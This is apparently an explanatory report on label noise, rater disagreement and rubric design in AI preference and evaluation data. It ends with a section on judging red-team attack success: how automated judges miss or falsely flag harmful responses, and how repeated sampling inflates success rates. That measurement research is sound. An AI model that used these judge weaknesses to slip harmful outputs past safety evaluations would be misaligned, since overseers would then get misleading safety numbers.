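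*Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) explains that Dawid–Skene assumes labellers err independently given the true label. If they don't, the method can accept a shared mistake as the true label. Suppose Ada is right about all ten responses, while Ben and Cal make the same mistake on four. The majority label is wrong on those four, so the method estimates Ada's error rate at 40% and Ben's and Cal's at zero. The next round gives Ada less weight, and further rounds never correct the mistakes.

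A set of items with trusted labels can help. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used Dawid–Skene to combine the labels of two language models, taking its starting estimates from 400 items that people had labelled. This works better than starting from the models' own labels, provided the people did not make the same mistakes as the models.

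### Averaging scores

When labellers give scores, researchers often average them. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates how much this helps:

$$R_k = \frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between two labellers' scores. $R_k$ is the reliability of an average of $k$ labellers, which is the expected correlation between that average and the average of another $k$ labellers. With a $\rho$ of 0.4, the reliability is 0.67 for three labellers and 0.77 for five, and it takes 14 to reach 0.9. The formula assumes that labellers are interchangeable and have independent random errors. It doesn't apply if researchers first remove the scores that disagree most.

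Averaging many labellers' scores removes their individual noise but not the preferences they share, so a reliable average can still be wrong. Suppose 30% of the variation in scores reflects the quality of the responses, 10% reflects a liking for long answers that all labellers share, and 60% is individual noise. Two labellers' scores then have a correlation of 0.4, partly because both like long answers. If length is unrelated to quality, the average of 14 labellers' scores has a reliability of 0.9 but a correlation with quality of only 0.82, and adding more labellers could never raise that correlation above 0.87.

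### Flagged labels in preference datasets

Checking every label by hand is expensive, so researchers use software to find suspicious ones. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, report very different results for five public datasets:

| Dataset | Labelled by | Items | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.77% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 38.97% |
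| UltraFeedback | AI | 97,816 | 6.09% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.58% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 118,251 | 1.44% |

Pan and colleagues used Cleanlab, an open-source program that compares each label with a model's predictions. It generally flags an item when the model gives a different label a probability that is high compared with what it usually gives that label on items that carry it. They call the flagged share an estimate of the noise in each dataset, but nobody checked whether the flagged labels were wrong.

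When a model's prediction doesn't match a label, the prediction may be wrong rather than the label. If the predictions match only 65% of a set of correct labels, the other 35% may look suspicious although none is wrong. HH-RLHF is especially hard to check this way because it records only which of two responses a person preferred. Its training set has about 160,800 pairs and the table lists twice as many items, which suggests that the model was given each response separately. A good response that lost to a better one would then look like a labelling error. HelpSteer has a helpfulness score for each response, which is easier to predict without seeing another response.

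The software can also miss errors. If labellers consistently favour a confident tone, a model trained on their labels learns the same preference, and the software doesn't flag those labels. GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback, and Wang and colleagues report that GPT-4 agrees with the reference labels on RewardBench only 86% of the time, so the 6% flagged in UltraFeedback may understate its error rate. Pan and colleagues nevertheless treated the three datasets with few flags as nearly clean, and used their labels as the correct answers when testing their own method.

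Estimates of how many labels in a dataset are wrong vary with the software used. In *RLTHF* (2025), a reward model's scores conflicted with 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF, while Cleanlab flagged 39%. When the researchers reversed that 25% and trained a chatbot on the result, its win rate against a baseline rose from 51.0% to 55.7%. On a summarisation dataset, reversing 20% of the labels raised the win rate only from 59.4% to 60.2%. The first result suggests that the reversals corrected more labels than they spoiled, but not that all 25% were wrong.

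Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared removing suspicious labels with reversing them. In one method, six reward models voted on each label, and the researchers removed or reversed the ones that most of the models rejected. They then trained a chatbot on the data and had a separate reward model score its responses:

| Dataset | Original labels | Suspicious labels removed | Suspicious labels reversed |
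|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Reversing a correct label creates an error, whereas removing it only discards useful data. Reversal helped on HH-RLHF but hurt on the other three datasets, which suggests that more of the suspicious labels in HH-RLHF were wrong. This evidence is indirect, because the reward model that scored the chatbot may favor the same kinds of responses as the six used in the vote.

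Liu and colleagues had more success reversing labels. They took the labels from a pool of 14 million discarded pairs, and their best model's average score rose from 85.8 to 88.6. They chose which labels to reverse partly by using a reward model trained only on labels that people had checked, which may explain why their choices were better.

### What people find when they check the labels

The only way to know whether a suspicious label is wrong is to have someone judge the item again. For *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025), three doctoral students in language processing checked 50 RewardBench items that the ten best reward models most often got wrong. Their majority verdict agreed with the published label on 98% of the items, so almost all of them were hard for the models rather than mislabeled.

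By contrast, *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates from human checks that 36% of the labels in one image benchmark are wrong. Selecting images that models fail on tends to collect wrong labels, because a model that gives the right answer to a mislabelled image appears to fail. RewardBench probably avoided this problem because, as Yeh and Li note, its creators had removed incorrect labels by hand. AI judges put the error rate in the image benchmark at 37% to 58%, but on one set of difficult images they missed almost all the errors that a person found.

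Wrong labels can also change which model seems best. *RePOPE* (2025) corrected the labels in a benchmark that tests whether models can tell if an object is in an image, and removed the ambiguous cases. Most models' false alarms almost doubled on one part and fell on another. Some models dropped to the bottom of the ranking.

Even corrected labels can contain mistakes. For *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026), people corrected two datasets of English sentences translated into formal logic, without seeing the tested models' answers. The researchers found many errors but expect that some remain, and they acknowledge that others might distinguish errors from ambiguities differently. They also found that language models rarely flagged a correct translation, so people could save time by checking the flagged ones first. They recommend testing this approach on a small sample before relying on it for a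 new dataset.

There is less evidence from human checks of preference datasets. In *Wait, that's not an option* (2024), three people checked 50 examples from a filtered part of HH-RLHF and found that over 40% of the preferred answers were factually wrong. Some of those preference labels may still be right, because the rejected answer may have been worse. The figure also may not apply to the rest of HH-RLHF.

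Rechecking random samples of both flagged and unflagged labels would give a better estimate, provided the labellers could look up facts and couldn't see the original verdicts. Suppose they found that 20% of the flagged labels in HH-RLHF and 5% of the others were wrong. The error rate for the whole dataset would be about 11%, far below the 39% that the software flagged. If every flagged label in HelpSteer was wrong, along with 10% of the others, its error rate would be about 13%, higher than HH-RLHF's even though the software flagged a much smaller share of its labels.

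## Vague rubrics and real differences of opinion

When two people label the same response differently, one of them may have made a mistake, they may have understood the rubric differently, or they may want different things from an AI model. A majority vote produces a single label in all three cases, so nobody can tell from the label whether to train the raters, rewrite the rubric or accept that people disagree.

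### One response, three disagreements

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that he has had a headache for three days. The chatbot suggests rest, water and a painkiller. It also advises him to see a doctor if the pain lasts another two days. Two raters, Nora and Sam, must decide whether the response "advises the user to seek medical care promptly". Nora says yes and Sam says no.

Sam may have skimmed the response and missed the last sentence. That would be a slip, and he would change his verdict if Nora pointed the sentence out.

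If he did read it, he may have taken "promptly" to mean today, while Nora took it to mean this week. Neither was careless, and they would probably agree if the rubric used "within 24 hours" instead.

Now suppose the rubric asks only whether the advice was good. Both raters think there is a 3% chance that the headache has a serious cause. Sam considers a missed illness 99 times as bad as an unnecessary appointment, so he would send the user to a doctor at any risk above 1%. Nora considers it 19 times as bad, so she would send the user only at a risk above 5%. They agree on what the response says, what the question means and how large the risk is, but disagree about the advice because their values differ.

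### Ten causes in four classes

*Diverging Preferences*, which first appeared in 2024, sorted real disagreements by cause. The researchers took pairs of responses from MultiPref and HelpSteer2 on which raters had picked different winners, leaving out pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. These disputed pairs made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. After studying 100 of them from each dataset, the researchers listed ten causes:

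| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | The prompt has several reasonable meanings | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Artistic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One response refuses, the other complies | 5% | 4% |
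| Refusals | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes in a response | 14% | 24% |

A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%. In one pair, a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the responses were 356 and 53 words long. In another, the user told the model to pretend to be a database server. One response described what a database server does, and the other imitated its command line.

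The researchers conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than rater error. But they inferred the causes from the text without asking the raters. Almost any two responses differ in length, so a disagreement caused by a misclick can look like one about length. The "errors" class covers mistakes in the responses, which raters may miss or weigh differently, and no class covers careless rating. The causes were also hard to identify. When three of the researchers independently sorted 50 new pairs from each dataset, their agreement (kappa) was only 0.59 and 0.58.

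### The same responses in two formats

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested whether disagreement depends more on the item or on how raters judge it. They took 720 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF and recruited 33 people through a graduate course in computer science. Each person scored single responses from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, chose between the same responses in pairs. Two people judged each item. Raters judged "quality," which the instructions deliberately left undefined.

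Neither format produced clearly better agreement. The weighted kappa was 0.48 for single scores and 0.43 for pairwise choices that included preference strength. When only the winner counted, the figures were 0.38 and 0.40.

However, people disagreed about different items in each format. They disagreed strongly on about 10% of single scores and 13% of pairs, but the overlap between the two sets was only 0.25, where 1 would mean that people disagreed strongly on the same items in both formats. Chance would give roughly 0.10 to 0.15. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that disagreement depends more on the format than on the item.

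Their experiment can't fully support this, because nobody judged the items twice in the same format. Suppose 40% of items are contentious in both formats, and two raters disagree strongly on a contentious item a quarter of the time. Each format would then flag 10% of the items, and the overlap would be 0.25 even though the format made no difference. The raters do seem to have been inconsistent for some reason. Each person picked the same winner in both formats only 60% of the time, hardly more often than two different people agreed within one format (54% to 59%).

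### How a rubric becomes inconsistent

A word in a rubric may have several reasonable meanings even if it seems clear to the person who wrote it. For *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists complete a 90-minute calibration round and then score 360 AI responses to invented messages about mental health problems. They scored each response from 1 to 5 on eight criteria.

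One criterion, "boundaries and ethical disclaimers", concerned how clearly a response conveyed the limits of an AI model. The strictest psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2, and explained in an interview that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI, not a professional. The most lenient psychiatrist was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. The strict psychiatrist gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 responses that the lenient one scored 4.

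Criteria can also overlap. The psychiatrists scored the severity of potential harm separately from its likelihood, but the two scores had a correlation of 0.91. They were probably recording one overall impression of danger twice, and that impression would count double in a total score. The overlap between criteria also varied by psychiatrist. The correlation between empathy and boundaries scores was 0.90 for one psychiatrist and 0.05 for another.

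Even the direction of a scale can cause confusion. Jafari and colleagues describe 5 as the best score on every criterion, but later treat high harm scores as a sign of greater danger. The strict psychiatrist's scores for the severity and likelihood of harm averaged 4.73 and 4.78. The researchers conclude that this psychiatrist found the responses inadequate and dangerous, but if 5 meant safest, the psychiatrist thought the responses were inadequate but unlikely to cause serious harm.

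Many rubrics don't say how much each criterion matters. Suppose two raters agree that one response scores 5 for accuracy and 2 for warmth, and that another scores 3 for accuracy and 5 for warmth. If one rater gives accuracy 70% of the weight, they prefer the first response by 4.1 to 3.6. If the other weights the criteria equally, they prefer the second by 4.0 to 3.5. Stating the weights in the rubric can prevent this disagreement, but its author then has to decide how much accuracy matters relative to warmth.

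Criteria may also change as people grade. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine people who build products with language models use a tool called EvalGen. They marked outputs as good or bad, and the tool used their grades to choose automatic checks. Most worked on a task in which a model extracted names of people, companies and other things from 100 tweets.

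Five of the nine people wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, or reinterpreted the criteria they had. Two at first rejected any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often this happened, they wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns. Another began to wonder whether "Nike" was acceptable when the tweet had said "#Nike". The researchers call this criteria drift, and argue that people can't fully define their criteria before they see the outputs.

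Some participants changed their earlier grades. Another twice marked an output as bad, despite not thinking it was, to stay consistent with previous grades. If nobody revisits the early items, reference labels may follow one standard at the start and another at the end. One participant suggested that everyone look at 20 examples before choosing criteria. The study was small and did not measure how many grades changed. Its participants were also free to set their own criteria, unlike most paid raters, but whoever writes the raters' rubric faces the same problem.

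### How often people agree on a criterion

HealthBench is a test of AI models on health conversations, released by OpenAI in 2025. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), a similar test in Chinese, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations. Physicians also judged whether responses met 34 shared criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgements.

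The physicians, usually two per case, disagreed on 22.5% of cases. They marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so two people answering at random at that rate would disagree on about 35%. The physicians' kappa was therefore only about 0.37. OpenAI reported their agreement as 55% to 75%, probably using a measure that gives "not met" verdicts as much weight as the more common "met" verdicts.

Few of the physicians were consistently stricter or more lenient than the others. The physician's identity explained 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and the criterion being judged explained 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% includes both disagreement about particular cases and real differences in whether responses met the criteria.

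Missing information predicted disagreement better than medical uncertainty did. Other physicians had classified some of the conversations by kind of uncertainty. Raters disagreed on 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty and 13.4% of those where only the medicine was uncertain, but on 28.0% of those where the user had left something out or been unclear. Raters may fill such gaps differently. One of the psychiatrists, talking about imagining who would receive a response, said, "I might imagine a different person than you do."

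These categories still explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Criteria that called for more value judgements caused slightly more disagreement, but this explained only about 1% of the variation. The analysis covered just 34 criteria from one project, so it can't show how much harm a badly written rubric would do.

Smaller studies show how much agreement can vary within one rubric. For Tan, Jaggi and colleagues (2026), in *Project KALEIDOSCOPE*, two people judged chatbot answers on 14 criteria while the team was developing an evaluation tool for Singapore's public sector. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts judged AI responses meant to give emotional support. The table compares criteria from these studies and the psychiatrists' experiment:

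| Raters and material | Higher agreement | Lower agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Two people, 108 chatbot answers | Structure: kappa 0.67 | Specificity: kappa 0.32 |
| Two experts, 60 emotional-support responses | Soothing: kappa 0.80 | Endorsing: kappa 0.40 |
| Three psychiatrists, 360 mental health responses | Active listening: ICC 0.30 | Boundaries: ICC 0.09 |

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between the responses. The psychiatrists' ICCs are very low, but their scores typically differed from their average by only about half a point. The ICCs were probably low partly because the responses were similar in quality and so had few real differences to detect. Disagreement was greatest where mistakes could be most dangerous. It was about 0.60 points for responses that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts,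 compared with 0.46 for those that risked punishing ADHD behaviour.

More detailed rubrics may not solve the problem. Tan and colleagues had language models write instructions for an AI judge from short and detailed descriptions of a criterion. The best result for structure came from a detailed description, but the best for specificity came from the shortest. The study tested AI judges, so people might benefit more from the extra detail.

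### Whether to reduce disagreement

The case for clearer instructions is strongest when raters have misunderstood each other. If Nora and Sam differ only over the word "promptly", keeping both answers preserves a flaw in the rubric rather than a difference in values. Clearer instructions helped the experts in *Multimodal RewardBench* agree more often. Developers also have to choose how their models behave, because a chatbot can't both remind a user that it is an AI and leave the reminder out.

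In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) accept that training and better guidelines can reduce mistakes, but argue that developers should preserve legitimate differences of opinion. They want datasets to include each person's label, and compare this to a court that issues one binding ruling but records the dissenting opinions. They argue that most disagreement is legitimate, citing *Diverging Preferences* as showing that rater error explains fewer than a quarter of disputes. That figure seems to come from the category for mistakes in the AI responses, so it doesn't measure how often raters make mistakes.

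A majority vote hides how much raters disagreed. A 3–2 vote and a 5–0 vote produce the same label, so a reward model can't learn from the label whether raters were divided. *Diverging Preferences* found that ordinary reward models were about as decisive on disputed pairs as on pairs where raters agreed, and training on every rater's label did not fix this. A reward model that predicted a range of rewards for each response was better at telling disputed pairs from agreed ones.

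Averaging scores has a similar problem. The lenient psychiatrist's scores for boundaries averaged 3.8 and the strict one's averaged 2.1. The midpoint, about 3, reflects a standard that neither holds. Jafari and colleagues doubt that further discussion would help, because it might push experts to conform or give up a defensible view of good care.

However, the psychiatrists would probably have agreed on nearly every item if the rubric had used a more precise criterion, such as whether the response said it came from an AI. They would still have disagreed about whether a response *should* say so, but whoever wrote the rubric would have settled that question for them. That is reasonable if the labels are meant to show whether a model follows the developer's rules, but misleading if the developer presents them as the psychiatrists' opinion of good care. The developer could learn both by asking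 separately whether a response says it came from an AI and whether it should.

Keeping every label preserves careless mistakes as well as opinions, and the opinions may come from an unrepresentative group. The three psychiatrists, for example, had all trained in the United States. Xu and colleagues recommend choosing raters as carefully as survey participants are chosen, which costs more.

### Tests for the cause

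Researchers can separate the three causes by changing one thing at a time and seeing whether the verdicts change:

| Test | If it was a slip | If they read the rubric differently | If they have different values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the same rater again later | The verdict often changes | It usually stays the same | It usually stays the same |
| Point out the passage the rater missed | The verdict changes | It stays the same | It stays the same |
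| Define the unclear word | The disagreement remains | The disagreement disappears | The labels may match, but opinions of the response still differ |

The lenient psychiatrist scored higher than the strict one in 52% of comparisons and lower in only 15%. If they had differed only through random slips, each should have given the higher score about equally often, so this points to a lasting difference. It doesn't show whether the cause was the rubric or their values, but interviews can help with that, as they did for boundaries.

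Researchers need raters to judge the same items twice to estimate how much disagreement comes from chance, unclear wording or different values. If raters differed only by chance, two people would disagree as often as one person disagrees with her own earlier verdict. Suppose two people disagree on 30% of items, and one person reverses her own verdict on 18%. The extra 12 percentage points come from lasting differences between people. If a clearer definition reduces disagreement between people to 22% and leaves reversals at 18%, unclear wording accounted for 8 of those points. Different values, or wording that is still unclear, account for the other 4. Raters who remember their first verdicts will make the lasting differences look larger than they are.

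Neither the HealthBench data nor the psychiatrists' experiment included repeated judgements, so we don't know how much of the disagreement in either came from chance. Borgohain and Mariathas call such a retest the highest priority for future work.

### Scoring a rater against many answers

Suppose six of ten people judge a response harmless and four judge it harmful. If the majority label is treated as correct, a new rater who calls the response harmful is marked wrong, but so would be four of the ten people who produced the label. If half the items on a test divide people this way and the rest are unanimous, members of the panel would match the majority label only 80% of the time on average, so an employer who requires 90% would reject raters for holding common opinions.

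One solution is to give the rater credit equal to the share of the panel that agrees with her. If 40% of the panel says "yes", then "yes" earns 0.4 and "no" earns 0.6, so she loses little credit for an unpopular verdict on a divided item and a lot on a unanimous one. But she still does best by guessing the majority's answer, so she gains nothing by noticing that people disagree.

The employer can reward that skill by asking her what share of people would call the response harmful and grading her estimate with the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between her estimate and each panel member's verdict, with "yes" counted as 1 and "no" as 0. If 40% of the panel says yes, an estimate of 40% scores 0.24, while 0% scores 0.40 and 100% scores 0.60. Lower scores are better, so she does best by giving the panel's true share.

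Xu and colleagues suggest two other measures for comparing an AI model's answers with people's, and employers could use both for raters too. One is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of the panel that gave answer $i$, and $q_i$ is the share the rater predicted. A perfect prediction scores 0. If 40% of the panel said the response was harmful, a prediction of 50% scores 0.02 and a prediction of 10% scores 0.31. A prediction of 0% scores infinity, because the rater ruled out an answer that some of the panel gave.

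The other measure, the Wasserstein distance, works better for scales because it depends on how far apart the scores are. Suppose half the panel gives a response 2 out of 5 and half gives it 4. A rater who predicts that everyone will give it 3 is one point off for each person, so her distance is 1. A rater who predicts that half will give it 2 and half 5 is one point off for only half the panel, so his distance is 0.5. The KL divergence would be infinite for both, because neither expected anyone to give a 4.

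All these scores measure how well a rater matches or predicts other people's opinions, so they are a poor guide to accuracy when a question has a right answer. If a confidently stated falsehood fools 70% of the panel, a rater gets the best Brier score by predicting that 70% will believe it, whether or not she does.

The panel also has to be large enough. If 40% of a ten-person panel agrees, that share has a standard error of about 15 percentage points. In 94% of HealthBench cases, exactly two physicians judged the response, so the share who thought it met a criterion could only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

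## Judging whether a red-team attack succeeded

A red-team attempt usually ends in a yes-or-no verdict on whether the attack worked. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that a judge, human or automated, counts as successes. Researchers compare models and attacks by this rate, but judges often use different criteria for success.

### Three questions in one verdict

A judge may ask whether the response broke one of the developer's rules, whether it would help someone do harm, or how severe that harm would be. These questions can lead to different verdicts on the same response.

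*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a red-teamer who asks for fake news. The model writes a joke headline about a pizza-powered Tesla and adds that it isn't true. If the developer's rule forbids writing fake news and makes no exception for jokes, the response breaks it. But a rater who asks whether the headline could deceive anyone would say the attack failed. Conversely, a summary of a celebrity's daily routine, taken from published interviews, may break no rule and still help a stalker.

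Wan and colleagues used different tests depending on severity. For requests about weapons or hacking, they counted an attack as successful if the model agreed and gave steps towards the goal, even if the steps would not work. For fake news or insults, the content had to be plausibly harmful, so obvious jokes did not count. When a model agreed to explain how to make a bomb but gave a recipe for sauce, they counted the attack as a failure because the model had not done what the user asked.

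Raters can't always apply such a test, even when it is written down. Wan, who labelled all 1,040 responses alone, found that someone with programming experience can judge whether code would work but may accept an invented claim about a country they don't know well. Wan and colleagues therefore treat the labels as one explicit standard rather than the truth.

Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, only five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. Most of the others borrowed a definition from earlier work or left the decision to an automated judge.

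### How often people agree

For an early Anthropic study, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) collected 38,961 attempts by 324 crowd workers to make a chatbot say harmful things. They left "harmful" undefined because they considered it too subjective. After each conversation, the worker rated their own attempt from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful). Three other people later rated each of 1,000 randomly chosen conversations on the same scale.

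The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two raters:

| Raters | Scale | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teamer and three reviewers | 0 to 4 | 0.32 |
| Red-teamer and three reviewers | Yes or no, with 3 and 4 as "yes" | 0.49 |
| Three reviewers only | Yes or no | 0.55 |

Ganguli and colleagues call this "poor to fair agreement". Some of the disagreement may come from a lack of expertise. The red-teamers sometimes asked for instructions that only a chemist or weapons specialist could evaluate, and the researchers did not know whether the red-teamers had that knowledge.

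### The red-teamer as judge

Red-teamers have reasons to call their own attempts successful. They have put work into the attempts, and some employers may pay a bonus for each success or keep only the people who find the most model failures.

Most of Ganguli and colleagues' red-teamers earned $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations, which rewarded speed. Some used a template to produce many nearly identical attempts. On average, red-teamers rated about 35% of attempts as successful.

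The reviewers agreed with one another more than they did with the red-teamers. If the yes-or-no kappa of 0.49 is roughly the average across all pairs of raters, the kappa between a red-teamer and a reviewer was about 0.43. The red-teamers may have exaggerated their success, but they could also have been stricter than the reviewers or known more about the subject. To detect exaggeration, researchers would need to compare the share of the same conversations that each group called successful.

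A red-teamer's verdict is still worth recording, since they know what they were trying to achieve. But someone else should decide whether the attempt succeeded.

### Matching raters to the targets of abuse

In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) had red-teamers try to make a Google model break a particular rule and record whether they thought it had. Two other people, who had not seen the dialogue before, then rated it on a four-step scale from "definitely broken" to "definitely not broken" and explained why. Across 8,360 dialogues, Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, was 0.50 for the full scale and 0.47 for yes-or-no verdicts.

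Even when the rule was named, raters disagreed about what it covered, such as whether a fictional story containing harmful stereotypes broke it. When a red-teamer had tricked the model into a harmful reply, some raters blamed the red-teamer instead of the model.

The researchers assigned medical and fact-checking professionals to dialogues in their fields. For hate speech and stereotypes, they tried to choose raters from the group under attack, reasoning that these people know the abuse best and have the strongest claim to judge it. In-group raters said the model had broken the rule in 45% of cases. For out-group raters, the paper's text gives 30% and its table gives 39%. Neither fits the table's separate out-group figures for hate speech and stereotypes, which are both 41%, so the real gap was probably about four points.

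The difference was statistically significant for hate speech (50% versus 41%) but not for stereotypes (44% versus 41%). In-group members judged 62% of the dialogues and out-group members 38%, so some of the gap may come from differences between the dialogues. The raters' explanations suggest that they also applied different standards. In-group raters more often objected to indirect references and "positive" stereotypes, while out-group raters more often objected when the model failed to challenge a user's offensive remark.

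Matching therefore changes both how many responses count as failures and which ones do. Whether it makes the labels more accurate depends on whose judgement the rule is meant to reflect.

When two ratings were at least two steps apart, a third person read the dialogue and both explanations, then gave another rating. Weidinger and colleagues found that these arbitrators usually weighed both arguments instead of just picking a side. The dataset kept all three ratings. However, "probably broken" and "probably not broken" are only one step apart, so two raters could give opposite yes-or-no verdicts without triggering arbitration.

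### An audit of automated judges

When researchers test thousands of attacks, people can't read every response, so automated judges evaluate most of them. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares such judges' verdicts with 6,642 human labels. The labeled responses came from four models, tested with five types of attack on 100 harmful requests.

The researchers labelled 2,370 responses themselves and used Labelbox, a data-labelling company, for the other 4,272. Labelbox's workers first had to pass a quiz of ten labelled examples. The researchers then reviewed 90 of the assignments and agreed with 95% of the verdicts on whether a response was harmful. Because they reviewed so few, the true agreement rate could plausibly be from 88% to 98%.

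Labellers scored responses from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a score of 3 or more counted as harmful. They judged whether the model was trying to comply, so a response could be labelled harmful even if its instructions wouldn't work.

To save labour, the researchers labelled only responses that an automated judge called StrongREJECT had flagged. People considered 1,437 of them harmful (22%) and 5,205 harmless (78%), so most of the flags were false alarms. The paper swaps the two percentages, but the ones given here match its counts.

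The researchers then tested four other automated judges on 2,746 of these responses, half of them harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. When the harmful requests were undisguised, one judge correctly classified 45% of one model's responses and 58% of another's. A second judge scored between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the attack, at ranking one model's harmful responses above its harmless ones, where guessing would score 0.5. Changing its cut-off for calling a response harmful could not fix this poor ranking. Combining several judges didn't solve the problem either, because they sometimes agreed on the wrong verdict.

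The audited responses were harder to judge than unfiltered ones, because StrongREJECT had already screened out most of the clear refusals. On Wan and colleagues' unfiltered responses, the judge that scored 45% and 58% in the audit agreed with the human labels well above chance (a kappa of 0.65). But an attack success rate counts the flagged responses, so a judge that can't find the false alarms among them is little help in correcting the rate.

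In one comparison, researchers multiplied each attack's reported success rate by the share of StrongREJECT's flags that were correct. The attack with the highest reported rate then had the lowest. This calculation corrects for false alarms but not for successes that StrongREJECT missed, because nobody labelled the responses it hadn't flagged.

### When success rates can be compared

In *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues argue that two attack success rates are comparable only if they estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare and measure those quantities accurately.

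One study that Chouldechova and colleagues examine fails the first condition. It reported that a new attack succeeded 89% of the time and an older one 31%. But the new attack produced 392 responses to each request, while the older one produced only one. A program then picked the most promising of the 392. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on another. If a model has a 1% chance of giving a harmful response on each try, it has about a 98% chance of giving at least one over 392 tries.

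False alarms also accumulate over repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless responses and its errors are independent, it has a 92% chance of flagging at least one of 50 harmless responses. A researcher who counts any flag as a success would then report that the attack nearly always works, even if the model never produced a harmful response.

The requests themselves can be a poor measure of safety. One set of 160 supposedly harmful requests included "How do adult content creators manage their online presence?", which a chatbot can answer without violating any reasonable reading of its developer's policy. Chouldechova and colleagues also checked ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's policy. Complying with one request would clearly have violated the policy, and seven others were borderline.

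Even with suitable requests and equal numbers of attempts, a judge's errors can distort the comparison:

$$\text{reported rate} = \text{hit rate} \times \text{true rate} + \text{false-alarm rate} \times (1 - \text{true rate})$$

In the researchers' example, attacks succeed against two models exactly half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of each model's responses. Yet the reported rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two models. These figures imply the hit and false-alarm rates in the table below. With the same error rates and slightly different true rates, the ranking reverses:

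| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's hit rate | 76% | 90% |
| Judge's false-alarm rate | 16% | 30% |
| True success rate | 55% | 45% |
| Reported success rate | 49% | 57% |

Model A is easier to attack, but the reported rates make it look safer. This can happen even if the same judge scores both models with equal overall accuracy.

Real rankings of models' vulnerability also depend on the judge. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an attack whose measured success rate was 24% against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36%, respectively, with a ChatGPT judge.

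Wan and colleagues traced a similar reversal to specific errors. They gave two versions of Meta's Llama model the same harmful requests. The success rates based on their human labels were 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The rates from the HarmBench classifier, an automated judge, were 4.4% and 1.9%, partly because it missed 14 of Llama 3's responses to misinformation requests. The rates from OpenAI's moderation tool were 3.5% and 7.7%, largely because it flagged 32 of Llama 3's refusals, mostly refusals to help make bombs or other weapons.

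Security scanners, programs that test models with large sets of attacks, have the same weakness. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) judged the same responses with a popular scanner's own judges and with a language model. The verdicts differed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of 25 attack categories, and on more than half of responses in six of those categories. These differences alone don't show which verdicts were right.

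Chouldechova and colleagues recommend measuring a judge's hit and false-alarm rates separately for each model and attack. Researchers can then correct the reported attack success rates if they have enough reliable human labels to estimate the judge's errors.

### When successes are rare

False alarms distort results most when few attacks succeed. Suppose 20 of 1,000 attempts, or 2%, succeed. A judge with a sensitivity (hit rate) of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5% flags 18 of the successes and 49 of the 980 failures. Only 18 of its 67 flags, or 27%, are right, and the reported success rate is 6.7%, more than three times the true rate.

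The same judge is much more trustworthy when successes are common:

| True success rate | Flags that are right | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 47.5% |
| 10% | 67% | 13.5% |
| 2% | 27% | 6.7% |
| 0.5% | 8% | 5.4% |

As a model becomes safer, the reported attack success rate levels off near the judge's false-alarm rate. If a developer cuts the true success rate to a quarter, from 2% to 0.5%, the reported rate falls only from 6.7% to 5.4%.

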